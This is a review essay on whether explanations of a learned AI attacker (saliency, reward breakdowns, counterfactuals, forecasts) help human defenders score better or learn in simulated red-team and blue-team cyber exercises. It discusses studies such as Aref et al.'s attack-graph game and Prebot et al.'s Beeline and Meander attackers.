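# Do explanations help people beat an AI opponent, and do people learn from them?

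## The exercise, the AI opponent and the kinds of explanation

A red-team and blue-team exercise is a rehearsal of a cyberattack. The red team attacks a computer network with its owner's permission, and the blue team defends it. According to *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the red team imitates a potential adversary to improve security by demonstrating what a successful attack would do and which defences work. The blue team typically has to hold out for a significant period under realistic working conditions. According to NIST's *White Team* entry, a white team referees the exercise by enforcing the rules and scoring the teams, and it normally draws up the lessons afterwards.

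Some of these exercises are very large. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) has run one called Locked Shields every year since 2010. CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) reports that the latest edition involved more than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations. Over two days, sixteen teams defended the power grids, 5G networks and satellite systems of an invented country against about 8,000 attacks.

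When people play the red team, the defenders, or blue team, can ask them afterwards why they attacked one server and not another. Defenders can't question a program that has learned to attack by trial and error, so researchers have built various kinds of explanation for its choices. The main questions for the blue team are whether these explanations help people predict the program's moves and score better against it, and whether people keep the skill once the explanations are gone.

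### How a program learns to attack

Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, describe a growing practice of training attackers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns to favour the actions that earn more. The attackers are trained in CyberBattleSim, an open-source simulator from Microsoft that represents a network as a graph, with machines as points and connections as lines. An attacker at first sees only a small part of the graph, and each machine it takes over may reveal others. Taking over a workstation might earn a reward of 10, while taking over a domain controller, the machine that checks logins for the whole network, might earn 100.

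In a toy example with those two rewards, the attacker already holds a laptop and has found a password for the file server on it. From the laptop it can reach the file server, which is also worth 10, and a workstation with an unpatched flaw. Only the file server connects to the domain controller. The attacker has two moves left.

The *state* describes which machines the attacker holds in this situation, what it has found and what it can reach. An attacker that sees only part of the network has only an *observation* of the state. The available *actions* are to attack the workstation or the file server. The *reward* is the number the attacker receives after each success. The *policy* is the rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each possible action.

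Many attackers arrive at a policy by estimating, for each state s and action a, the total reward that will follow. Researchers write this estimate as Q(s, a) and usually discount later rewards, here by a factor of 0.9 per move. If the blue team blocks nothing, the two options come out as follows:

- File server first, then domain controller: 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100
- Workstation first, then file server: 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19

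So the attacker goes for the file server. It does not begin with these numbers. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the program corrects its estimate a little after every attempt:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Over many practice attacks, these corrections pass the value of the domain controller back to the move that opens the way to it.

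A person could print out and read the estimates for four machines, but a hundred machines, each either held or not, have more than 10³⁰ possible states, too many to list in a table. Designers instead use a neural network to approximate the estimates, so the policy is encoded in thousands or millions of numerical weights. No single weight represents "reach the domain controller". Goel and colleagues point out that even the developers usually watch only total reward and success rates. From those figures they often cannot tell a coherent strategy from a useless habit, such as connecting to the same service repeatedly because each connection adds a little reward.

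The blue team knows even less, since it sees only its own losses and some or all of the attacker's actions. When the attacker compromises the file server, its policy may place a high value on the server itself or on the route to the domain controller, or the move may have been a random one, which learning programs make to explore. The right response is to guard the server in the first case, cut the route in the second, and change nothing in the third.

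### Six ways to explain one move

Here, an explanation is information about why the attacker acts as it does, beyond the record of its actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they try to explain a single action, a sequence of actions, or the whole policy. Most of the explanations that experimenters have shown people take one of six forms, and the attack on the file server can illustrate all six.

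Highlighted inputs, which researchers call saliency maps when the input is an image, mark the parts of the state that most affected the choice. One way to find them is to change one part of the state at a time and see how the estimates change. Deleting the stored password lowers the value of attacking the file server from 100 to 9, because the attack fails and only the workstation is left for the second move. Deleting the laptop's screen resolution changes nothing. The defender's display would therefore show the password in a bright colour and the screen resolution in a dull one. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, told their participants that such a map was "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". The comparison is easy to grasp but loose, since the colours show only how much an estimate changed. They don't show how the password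 helps the attack.

A reward breakdown fills that gap. It splits the estimate into parts that add up to the whole: Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), with one term for each type of reward c. The file server's 100 consists of 10 for the server and 90 for the domain controller behind it. The workstation's 19 includes nothing for the domain controller. Two sets of bars can show the defender that most of the value lies one step beyond the machine under attack. The bars show the attacker's estimates, which may be wrong. The version that Anderson and colleagues used also requires designers to separate the types of reward during training, so a blue team cannot add it to just any attacker.

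"What if" cases, or counterfactuals, describe a similar situation in which the policy would have chosen differently. For example, without the password on the laptop, the attacker would have chosen the workstation, which would then be worth 10 against 9. This is unusually practical for a defender, because it identifies something to remove. The altered situation must be possible, though, and programs that generate counterfactuals do not always ensure this. Saulières reproduces an example from the video game Ms Pac-Man in which the altered screen no longer contains Ms Pac-Man.

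An explanation can also be a rule in words that applies to more than one move, such as "If you hold a password for a server that connects to the domain controller, use it before you attack any workstation." Some programs learn their policy as rules from the start, so the rules are exactly what the program follows. The rules can also come from a second, simpler model that has learned to imitate the neural network, and they are then only as good as the imitation. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) turned machine-learned rules into text for people learning a game, linked the text to the position on the board and showed the player's wrong move beside a better one.

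Selected replays show the attacker's moves, and the viewer has to infer the reasons for them. It is hard to choose which of thousands of recorded attacks to show. An algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS uses the Q-values to find states where the choice of action matters a great deal, and adds the moves just before and after. The file-server decision would be a good candidate, because one option is worth 100 and the other 19. The clip would run from the discovery of the password to the takeover of the domain controller.

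An opponent forecast gives only probabilities. Suppose the attacker values the file server above the workstation. If it takes its highest-valued action four times in five and otherwise picks at random between the two, the forecast is 90% for the file server and 10% for the workstation. A forecast is hardly an explanation, since it gives no reasons, but it is included here because the experiment closest to a real red-and-blue contest used one.

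Reasons can be more useful than forecasts when the situation changes. If the blue team cuts the link between the file server and the domain controller, the 90% forecast is out of date until someone recalculates it. But a defender who has understood the reward breakdown can work out that the file server has lost its special value and that both first moves are now worth 19. An attacker that wasn't trained on such a network may still attack the file server, so reasons apply to new situations only as far as the attacker's policy does.

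### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Studies of explanations measure different things under similar names, and a gain in one of them is weak evidence for the others.

The easiest measure to collect is people's feeling of understanding. Experimenters ask people how clear an explanation was, how confident they are or how much they trust the system. A defender may give top ratings to an explanation that highlights a password and still not know where the attacker will go next.

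Predicting the next move tests the defender's mental model, the person's own idea of how the AI decides. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024), participants could watch an AI player's games, rewind them and read the explanations for past moves, but they couldn't see the next move until they had committed to a guess. A written account of how the AI works also tests the mental model, and Anderson and colleagues scored it separately from prediction. That seems wise, because someone can describe the attacker's general aim correctly but misjudge a particular move, or guess moves well from habit but describe the aim wrongly.

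Task performance is the score in the contest while the explanation is on the screen. Predicting the attack improves this score only if the defender can act on the prediction. A blue team may foresee the attack on the file server and still lose, because shutting the server down would stop the whole office from working. A defender can also score well against this attacker without predicting anything, by always guarding the file server because it seems important. *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (2019) measured task performance in a game against an autonomous opponent. Each participant played with and without short textual hints. Both versions contained all the information needed to decide, so that any difference would come from the explanation and not from extra facts.

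Retention is how well people perform after the explanation is removed. A defender who shields whichever machine has the highest percentage beside it may do very well until the percentages disappear. To measure retention, an experiment needs another round of play or testing without the display, and preferably a measurement from before the display appeared. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* used this design, with tests before and after a training stage in which only one group received explanations. A harder test, of transfer, also changes the attacker or the network.

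### Explaining an opponent is not like explaining an adviser

Most research on explainable AI concerns systems meant to help people. For example, a program flags a file as malicious, and an analyst wants to know why before deleting it. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022) reviewed explainable machine learning in computer security and classed 58% of the work as assistance for the users of a model. People who use such systems have to decide when to rely on them. A good explanation should lead the analyst to accept the right suggestions and reject the wrong ones, and researchers have built scores to measure this.

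An AI opponent gives the defender no recommendation to accept or reject, so the defender has to work out how to counter it. Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, therefore leave reliance scores out of their attack-graph experiment, because the only thing to record is which machine the person chose to defend. Findings about trust in advice carry over poorly to this setting. Scepticism may protect an analyst from a bad adviser, but a blue team can't use it to work out which server to guard.

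In the scheme of Nadeem and colleagues, a blue team reading an explanation of an AI attacker most closely resembles the adversary, who studies explanations of a model to find its weaknesses. The blue team does much the same thing for a legitimate purpose. It also has a problem that users of an AI adviser seldom have, because an adaptive opponent changes its play in response to events during the contest. An explanation that accurately describes the attacker's policy in round ten may therefore mislead the team by round thirty.

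An exercise also differs from a real attack because its organisers own the red team's software and can inspect it, while defenders facing a real intruder will not have reward bars to consult. For explanations to be useful outside the exercise, what defenders remember and can apply elsewhere matters more than how they score while the explanations are displayed.

### Why the direct evidence is thin

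A direct test needs a human defender, an AI attacker that has learned its policy, an explanation of that attacker and a measured score. Very few studies have all four. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within explainable reinforcement learning, 55 included a user study of any kind. Nadeem and colleagues found user studies in only 14% of cases in the security literature. Goel and colleagues explain a learning attacker in detail but have not yet tested the explanations on practitioners. CyberBattleSim has no active defender for a person to replace. The experiment by Aref and colleagues comes closest. People defended a small network against a learning attacker and were scored, but the display showed them a forecast without the reasons for it.

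The rest of the evidence has to come from settings that lack one or more of these elements. Experiments with simple games include explanations and careful measurements, but often don't pit the person against the AI. Expert Go and chess players have years of experience with programs stronger than they are, but usually no one has designed explanations for these players. In audits of AI models, investigators look for a hidden flaw or goal, which is close to working out an opponent's aim, but the model may not be playing against them. Live cyber exercises have real defenders under real pressure, but rarely a comparison group.

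## Experiments that show defenders an explanation during play

In the experiment by Aref and colleagues, 80 people each defended a small simulated cloud network against a program that was learning to attack it. Half of them saw a forecast of the attacker's behaviour, and the two groups finished with almost the same score. Forecasts may not help human defenders, or the game may have left so little room for improvement that even a good forecast could not have raised the score much.

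### A forecast printed on the attack graph

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and all reported working in software or IT services. They saw an attack graph with six nodes. Each node represented a weakness in the cloud system and held a certain amount of data, and the lines showed how an attacker could get from one node to the next. In each of 40 rounds, the participant chose one node to guard and the attacker chose one to strike. The attacker captured its target only if the participant had guarded a different node. The score for the round was the share of the data that stayed safe.

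Everyone had a table of the payoffs for each pair of choices and learned after each round where the attacker had struck. Forty people played with only this information, and the other forty also saw probabilities printed along the lines of the graph.

The probabilities came partly from the attacker's own estimates Q(s, a). A formula called softmax turns the estimates into a forecast:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

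The sum runs over all possible targets a′. The target with the highest estimate gets the highest probability, and β, which the experimenters set to 1, controls how strongly the forecast favours it. If there were only two targets, with estimates of 2 and 1, their weights would be e² ≈ 7.4 and e¹ ≈ 2.7, and the forecast would be 73% for the first and 27% for the second.

Another formula turns this into the chance of each next state s′ of the network, given the node d that the defender guards:

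P(s′ | s, d) = Σ P(s′ | s, d, a) × π(a | s)

The sum is over the attacks. The term P(s′ | s, d, a) comes from the attack graph, and the program re-estimated it every five rounds from how often the attacker had exploited each node. Suppose this term gives an unguarded node a 0.5 chance of being compromised when the attacker strikes it. If the player guards the node valued at 1, the forecast chance of losing the other node is 0.5 × 0.73, or about 37%.

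A player who sees 37% beside a line can't tell where the number comes from. The attacker's estimate of the data on that node may be high, attacking the node may take few resources, or earlier attacks there may have succeeded. All of these factors go into the probability, but none appears on the screen, so the display counts as a forecast rather than an explanation with reasons.

The design follows cognitive hierarchy theory, which sorts players by how many steps they reason about each other. The attacker counts as level 0 because it learns from its own rewards and keeps no model of the defender. A level-1 player works out the best reply to a level-0 opponent, and would need the printed probabilities to do so. Aref and colleagues also built an automated defender that used these probabilities. In longer simulations on graphs with at least four nodes, it protected slightly more data than an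 automated defender without them, so the information has some value to a program that can use it fully. Aref and colleagues point out that the theory does not predict that people will score higher when shown the probabilities.

People with forecasts kept 0.859 of the data safe on average, and people without them kept 0.853. The 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.006 runs from −0.006 to 0.019, so the data are consistent with either a slight harm or a modest gain. The gap was wider later in the session, at 0.018 in rounds 21–30 and 0.015 in rounds 31–40, but both intervals include zero. None of the four ten-round stages showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple tests.

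*Human-AI Collaboration in Cloud Security* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2025) appears to describe the same sessions as the later analysis, since the number of participants, the posting times and the session times all match. This earlier paper concluded that the forecasts had led to "enhanced data protection", but it reported no statistical test of the difference between the two human groups. The later analysis tested that difference and found no reliable gain.

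The clearest result of the experiment was that the outcome of one defence influenced where people defended next, whether or not they saw forecasts. After a success, people guarded the same node again 36% of the time with forecasts and 27% without. After a failure, they did so only 13% and 8% of the time, respectively. Choosing at random among six nodes would give 17%, and the automated defenders showed no comparable pattern. Aref and colleagues connect the human pattern with prospect theory, which holds that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. They add that a simpler habit of staying after a win and switching after a loss would produce the same pattern.

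### Why the scores could hardly differ

The attacker can capture only one node per round, so even bad play earns a high score. If six nodes hold 10, 8, 6, 5, 4 and 3 units of data, 36 in all, the defender's worst possible score is 26/36, or about 0.72, from losing the node with 10 units. The experimenters drew the actual values at random between 1 and 10, with a little noise added, so the range of possible scores was similarly narrow.

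The following scores are calculated from this example and are not results of the experiment. A defender who guards a random node leaves any particular node open five times in six, and an attacker who strikes at random chooses that node one time in six. Each node therefore loses an average of 5/36 of its value per round, so the expected score is 31/36, about 0.86, whatever the nodes are worth. If the attacker instead always strikes the node worth 10, the random defender loses it five times in six and scores about 0.77 on average.

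| Defender | Attacker strikes at random | Attacker always strikes the top node |
|---|---|---|
| Guards a random node | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Always guards the top node | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Always guards the least valuable node | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Whether a forecast can raise the score depends mainly on how predictable the attacker is. The best defence beats the worst by 0.28 against a predictable attacker, but by only about 0.03 against a random one, where no forecast can help because there is nothing to predict.

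To explore, the attacker in the experiment chose its target at random about 66% of the time in rounds 1–10, then 32%, 16% and 8% in the following stages. It made about 12 random attacks in 40, more than half of them in the first ten rounds. Neither formula behind the forecast includes these random moves, so early in the session the forecast described a choice that the attacker made only about a third of the time.

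Both groups' averages are close to 0.86, the average score for random guessing against a random attacker. The participants were not necessarily guessing, since a guesser's score would drop once the attacker began to prefer valuable nodes, but an average near 0.86 is poor evidence of skill. The difference between the groups is also tiny. On the example network, 0.006 per round adds up to about 9 units over 40 rounds, less than one capture of the top node.

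The sample was small for such a narrow scale. With 40 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it was at least 0.63 standard deviations, or about 0.017 on the score, based on the reported figures. In the example, the best defence beats random guessing by only 0.019 when the attacker is random, so even perfect play would barely have been detectable in the early rounds. Aref and colleagues estimate that a trial would need about 175 people per group to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

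The experimenters also did not assign people to the two groups at random. They posted the two games as separate tasks on the same morning, and the task a worker accepted determined their group. One group may have had more careful or more experienced workers, which could easily make a difference as large as 0.006.

The last ten rounds are more informative because only 8% of the attacks were random by then, so a good forecast could help more. The forecast group still led by just 0.015. Perhaps the forecasts were wrong too often, or people ignored them. The comparison group may also have worked out the attacker's preferences from the payoff table and 30 rounds of watching. Aref and colleagues don't report how accurate the forecasts were, so I find it hard to tell which explanation is right. I think the experiment is good evidence against a large benefit in this game, but weak evidence about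 forecasts of a trained attacker.

### A forecast still leaves the defender work to do

A defender with an accurate forecast still has to work out which node to guard. Suppose the attacker has a 60% chance of striking a node worth 3 and a 40% chance of striking one worth 10. The defender would lose 1.8 units on average by leaving the first node open and 4 by leaving the second open, so the defender should guard the second, even though it is the less likely target. Participants had a few seconds per round to make this calculation for six nodes, using probabilities from the graph and values from the payoff table.

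Forecasts have worked better where people could act on them directly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as possible. They trained a separate neural network on recordings of an AI cook to predict the cook's next few actions. The human partner saw the predictions as arrows on the kitchen floor. With the arrows, teams performed better and players were more aware of the situation.

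These forecasts also came without reasons, so missing reasons alone cannot account for the weak result in the attack game. Reading an arrow that points to a player's next square takes no arithmetic. The AI cook also shares its partner's goal and gains nothing by being hard to predict. An attacker that adapts to its defender would abandon a target once the defender started guarding it, and the forecast would then have to change.

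### Hints that contain reasons

The hints in *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* included reasons. The player crosses a military barracks on a grid while eight programs head for their own destinations. When two paths cross, printed rules determine who goes first. In the simplest version, the higher rank has priority unless the lower-ranked party is on a task and the higher-ranked one is not. The programs always obey the rules, and four of the eight have priority over the player. A player who misjudges who has priority either collides with a program or steps aside for one that is also stepping aside.

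To produce a hint, the software runs a short argument in the background between the player's side and the program's side. Each side may cite only rules that are true of it at that moment, and a side wins when the other cannot answer its last argument. The hint shows a winning argument and a losing one, for instance that the other party has the higher rank but only the player is on a task. The programs use the same rules to decide whether to give way, so the hint gives the actual reasons for their behaviour, which designers can seldom do for a neural network.

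The 35 participants were students and staff at a university. Each played once with hints and once without, under an easy set of two rules, a medium set of four or a hard set of nine. With nine rules, players scored higher with hints than without (p = 0.019). Their scores also improved more with hints than those of players with two rules (p = 0.0004) or four rules (p = 0.015), as did their collision counts. With two rules, players did better without hints (p = 0.03).

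The groups had only 11 or 12 people each, and the tests checked for an effect in only one direction, which makes a low p-value easier to reach. The harm under easy rules is the less certain finding, because the experimenters tested for it after forming their main hypotheses about the benefits. The pattern fits what players said in interviews. Six of the 11 people with easy rules found the hints useless, five of the 12 with medium rules used them to check their own reasoning, and nine of the 12 with hard rules called them very useful and mainly relied on them.

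That reliance makes the benefit hard to interpret. The hints added no new facts, but they replaced reasoning the player would otherwise have to do. A player who reads the winning argument can move correctly without learning how the nine rules interact. The order of the rounds alternated, so about half of the players went from a round with hints to one without. This could have served as a small test of retention, but the published analysis compares the two orders only for the questionnaire answers.

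The programs are also mild opponents. They compete with the player for space but don't try to make the player lose. They follow fixed rules instead of a learned policy, so a hint about them never goes out of date. The experiment therefore shows that reasons can help people deal with programs whose aims conflict with theirs when the programs' logic is complicated. It doesn't show that reasons help against an attacker that changes its play.

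### Explanations from AI teammates

When the AI is a teammate, it and the person work toward the same goal, but the person still has to read explanations while playing. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) reports two such experiments in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build. The person and a robot had to build a house of 89 pieces. The robot collected materials and crafted some of the parts, but only the person could build.

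The robot chose its actions with small decision trees, which are branching sequences of yes-or-no questions. Each participant went through three conditions in random order. The screen showed the tree with the current path highlighted in one condition, a short status text such as "Chop Birch Wood" in another, and no explanation in the third.

In one experiment, 48 people watched recorded play that stopped every two minutes so they could answer questions. Explanations, shown as a tree or as text, made no reliable difference to answers about what was happening at that moment, probably because everyone could already see the robot's view. Both kinds improved answers about how the robot made decisions, the tree more than the text. Only the tree helped people predict what the robot would do next or what would make it act differently.

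The other experiment measured how quickly 30 people finished the house with the robot's help. The tree, which had been best for understanding, did not speed anyone up. Paleja and colleagues split the participants into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast they had built the same house alone. Novices finished faster with the status text than with no explanation or with the tree. Experts finished more slowly with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the display included the robot's guesses about their actions as well as its plans.

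The exact boundary between experts and novices means little, because it was drawn from the data and the groups were small. Even the "novices" had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Still, the two experiments are strong evidence that better predictions need not produce better play. Participants rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without an explanation, although the tree had not made them faster, so their opinions would have been a poor guide to whether it improved their play.

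Paleja and colleagues designed their robot's policy by hand. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) used an AI cook in Overcooked that had learned its policy. One part of the policy picks a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and another part carries it out, so the cook can report its subtask without a separate model to explain the network. The cook announced its subtask when this might matter to its partner, such as when the partner was in its way. Fourteen people read the announcements, ten heard them, and fourteen played without them.

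Over four 80-second sessions, people without explanations averaged 125 points and people with them averaged 114, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). People with explanations improved faster, by 9.3 points per session against 4.6, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.087). Judging from the averages and rates, people without explanations rose from about 118 points to 132 and people with them rose from about 100 to 128, so the faster improvement was mostly catching up. Nearly all participants were keen video-game players, so the study provides little evidence about whether novices would benefit.

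Unexpectedly, people who heard the cook's announcements rated their bond with it at 3.2 out of 7, lower than those who read the same words (4.3) or played with a silent cook (4.7). Fernandes and Sardinha suspect this was because the cook's policy chooses its subtask again at every time step, so it could announce one subtask and then do another. One participant noticed this and began to watch what the cook did instead of what it announced. A blue team would face the same problem with an attacker that chooses its target again every round.

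### Does reading cost attention?

Paleja and colleagues think that the explanations distracted their experts. Experienced players could probably guess what a cooperative robot would do, so they gained little from the display and still had to look at it. They slowed down further when the display showed more information, which fits this account. But a standard questionnaire about mental workload showed no reliable difference between the conditions. People may not notice or remember the many short glances that slow them down, so this result does not rule out distraction, but it leaves only indirect evidence for it.

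In the barracks game, players lost one unit of fuel for every ten seconds they took and five for each collision. A hint that took ten seconds to read therefore saved a net four units if it prevented a collision, but lost one if it only confirmed what the player already knew. This may be why hints seemed to hurt players with two rules and help players with nine. Players with hard rules also saved more time with hints than players with easy rules (p = 0.04), although a test across all three groups found no reliable difference in time.

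Explanations shown during play can also go unread, which spares people the effort of processing them. Several participants who received written announcements from the AI cook did not notice them until later sessions. One watched the middle of the screen so closely that they did not see the messages at the bottom until the last session. Spoken announcements solved that problem, but people who heard them scored about the same as people who could read them (116 and 113 points) and reported similar workloads. An experiment that finds no benefit from an explanation should therefore check whether people looked at it.

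The session times in the attack game point in the opposite direction. People with forecasts finished in 378 seconds on average, compared with 460 for people without them. The medians were 255 and 342 seconds, or roughly 6.5 and 8.5 seconds per round. Aref and colleagues did not test this difference, and it came mostly from the slowest sessions, some of which may have included breaks.

If the difference is real, the forecasts may have helped people focus on a few likely targets and decide more efficiently, or people may have stopped thinking for themselves and followed the forecasts. Total session time and an unchanged score are consistent with both explanations. Aref and colleagues suggest timing each decision and occasionally showing a wrong forecast. People who merely follow the forecasts would lose data whenever one was wrong, while people who check them against the attacker's past moves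 would sometimes catch the error.

In the attack game, the program waited for the player to choose, so reading slowly did not lower the score. In the kitchen, barracks and Minecraft experiments, the clock kept running while people read. None of these experiments moved the explanations to a pause between rounds, when experts could study them without losing time.

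## Experiments on repeated play against an attacker without explanations

In the attack game, people who saw no forecast still played 40 rounds against the same attacker. Any exercise offers this kind of practice, so an explanation is worth adding only if it helps people do better, or improve sooner, than they would through repeated play alone.

People can get better at a game quickly through practice alone. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) had 32 people each play one of three simple games at least 11 times, without explanations, and compared their moves with those of a computer search. All 12 people who played Four in a Row chose the best column more often in their last three games than in their first three. In a small version of Othello, 10 of 11 people got better at the positions where one move was clearly best. The groups were small, but 12 out of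 12 people would rarely improve by luck. A cyberattack is harder to follow than these games because the defender sees only part of what the attacker does.

### Two scripted attackers

Prebot, Du and Gonzalez (2023) recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games* and randomly assigned each to one of two scripted attackers. Only 12 had both a relevant master's degree and more than five years' experience in network operation and security.

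The network belonged to an invented manufacturer and had seven machines in three zones. The outer zone held staff computers, the middle zone held enterprise servers, and the inner zone held the operational server, which the attacker was trying to reach. The defender saw a table listing each machine's latest suspicious activity and known level of compromise, and took one action per step. Monitor checked the whole network, Analyze inspected a single machine, Remove deleted malicious code from a machine, and Restore recovered a machine from a backup. The defender lost points for every machine on which the attacker had gained administrator rights.

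The Beeline attacker follows a scripted route to the operational server. It scans the outer zone, breaks into a staff computer and raises its access from ordinary user to administrator. It then takes over an enterprise server and scans the middle zone. These actions take about eight steps. Next it attacks a second enterprise server and goes from there directly to the operational server, where it disrupts production until the defender removes it or the episode ends. A defender who does nothing for 25 steps loses 160 points.

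Meander, which has no such route, tries to gain administrator rights on every machine in a zone before it moves to the next. Its first eight steps look much like Beeline's, but then it turns to other machines and reaches the operational server later, so a passive defender loses only 100 points.

A defender who has seen Beeline a few times can therefore guess around step eight that the second enterprise server is next, and use Remove there in time to block the attack. The next target is harder to guess against Meander, because it visits more machines on the way.

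Everyone first played two practice games of ten steps, too few to tell the attackers apart. They then played seven episodes of 25 steps against their assigned attacker, starting from the same network each time and with no time limit.

### What seven episodes taught

People lost an average of 56.1 points per episode against Beeline and 34.8 against Meander. Beeline also disrupted the operational server about twice as often, 0.94 times per episode compared with 0.49 for Meander.

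Both losses and disruptions fell with practice against Beeline (p < 0.001 for each). Against Meander, neither fell reliably (p = 0.29 for losses and 0.07 for disruptions). Prebot and colleagues also compared the two groups directly and found that they changed differently (p = 0.005 for losses and p < 0.001 for disruptions). People did not become reliably faster at getting an attacker off the operational server, so the improvement seems to have come from stopping Beeline before it reached the server.

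Prebot and colleagues also classified the defenders' actions as reactive if they repaired a machine the attacker had already taken, proactive if they blocked an attack before it succeeded, and passive if they only monitored or analysed. Over the seven episodes, the reactive share fell and the proactive share rose, though the rise was statistically significant only against Beeline (p < 0.001, compared with p = 0.068 against Meander). Even against Beeline, only 19% of actions were proactive on average, and nearly half were passive.

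People who defended proactively also lost less. The correlation between the proactive share and the loss was 0.66. It is positive because the game records losses as negative numbers, so a defender on −20 has a higher score than one on −80.

The scoring method produces part of this correlation. Using Remove on a machine counts as proactive if it prevents an attack from succeeding, and so does repeating an action that worked. Using Remove on the wrong machine doesn't count. The proactive share therefore partly measures how often people guessed correctly, and correct guesses save points by definition. Telling defenders to act earlier might not help if they still don't know where to act.

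Nobody asked the participants to predict Beeline's next move, so the experiment cannot show how well they understood the attacker. Some may have worked out that it was heading for the operational server, while others may have learned only that cleaning a certain server at a certain moment tended to work, which would not help against an attacker that took a different route.

General experience in cybersecurity did not replace practice against this attacker. People with more experience used Analyze more and lost slightly more points (experience had a correlation of −0.27 with the score). Prebot and colleagues suggest that these people focused too much on analysis, which uses up a step without stopping the attacker.

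### Was Beeline easier to learn, or was there more to gain?

Prebot and colleagues think that people improved against Beeline because its route is short and consistent, which makes it easier to form a mental model of Beeline and predict its next move. They also mention that people may have improved because Beeline did more damage at first, which left them more room to improve. By the end, their losses were only down to about the same level as those of people facing Meander.

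Averaged over the session, both groups lost 35% of what a passive defender would have lost (56.1 out of 160 and 34.8 out of 100). The people facing Meander still had about a third of the possible damage left to prevent, and they made no reliable progress in preventing it. However, some of that loss may be unavoidable even for a perfect defender, and the experiment doesn't measure how much.

*Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (Du, Prebot and Gonzalez, 2024) compared the human results with those of simulated defenders, 40 for each attacker, that each played 2,000 episodes. The simulated defenders reduced their losses against both Meander and Beeline. So defenders can improve against Meander with enough practice, and seven episodes may have been too few for people to learn its longer route. The simulation can't show how many episodes a person would need, but the number is probably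 well below 2,000, because people learned more efficiently than the simulated defenders.

### Learning by recalling similar cases

The simulated defenders follow instance-based learning theory, according to which people choose by recalling what happened in similar situations. Each memory, or instance, records a situation, the action taken and the result. A memory's *activation* is how easily it comes to mind. The simulated defender judges each action by averaging its remembered results, giving more weight to memories with higher activation. Du and colleagues call this averaging *blending*. The defender then picks the action with the best average.

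Suppose a defender sees a scan of the second enterprise server and considers whether to clean the server or keep monitoring. The numbers here are invented. Cleaning has usually stopped the attack and cost only 2 points, but sometimes the attack came elsewhere and cost 12. If the good result has a weight of 0.8 and the bad one 0.2, the blended value is:

0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−12) = −4.0

Monitoring has lost the defender 3 points on some occasions and 9 on others, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, so its value is −6.6. The defender cleans the server instead. Cleaning keeps working against Beeline, and each success adds another memory in its favour.

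Now suppose the attacker changes its route. Cleaning the server fails, and the defender loses 12 points. The defender easily recalls this recent failure, which raises the weight of the bad result to 0.4 and lowers the value of cleaning to −6.0. This is still better than the alternative, at −6.6, so the defender wrongly cleans the server again. After that fails too, the weight rises to 0.55, the value drops to −7.5, and the defender stops cleaning.

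According to this theory, successful practice against a fixed attacker makes people slower to adapt when the attacker changes, because new memories have to outweigh the old ones. A timely warning about the new route could prevent both losses. But a defender who had memorised a description of the old route might rely on it even longer.

### An attacker that counts the defender's moves

Beeline and Meander differ in speed, route and damage, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of predictability. Moisan and Gonzalez (2017), in *Security under Uncertainty*, used a much simpler game in which only the attacker's way of choosing differed. In each of 100 rounds, the attacker either hacked or did nothing, and the defender either watched the network or didn't. The defender's average points were as follows:

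| | Attacker hacks | Attacker does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Defender watches | +3 | −2 |
| Defender doesn't watch | −10 | 0 |

Moisan and Gonzalez recruited 927 people, who started with 200 points each. People saw the choices labelled "A" and "B" and the attacker labelled an "opponent". They knew only that the opponent was trying to take as many of their points as possible. Each person faced a random, a minimax or an adaptive attacker.

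The random attacker hacked half the time. Players earned half a point per round on average by watching and lost five by not watching, so the best plan was to watch every round.

The minimax attacker hacked at random in 2 rounds out of 15, a rate derived from game theory to limit its own worst outcome. At that rate, defenders lose an average of 1.33 points per round whether or not they watch.

The adaptive attacker counted how often the defender had watched so far and chose its best reply to that frequency. With these payoffs, it hacks whenever the defender has watched in fewer than two-thirds of the rounds. A defender who works this out can watch for two rounds, skip one and repeat. The attacker then hacks only in the two rounds when the defender is watching, which earns the defender 6 points every three rounds.

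| Attacker | Average final points | Best possible average |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 156 | 250 |
| Adaptive | 132 | 395.5 |
| Minimax | 67 | 66.7 |

Every way of playing against the minimax attacker leads to the same average score, so the near-perfect result against it does not measure skill. With these payoffs, players cannot exploit this attacker, although Moisan and Gonzalez describe it as easy to exploit. An explanation of the attacker could not have raised the average score either.

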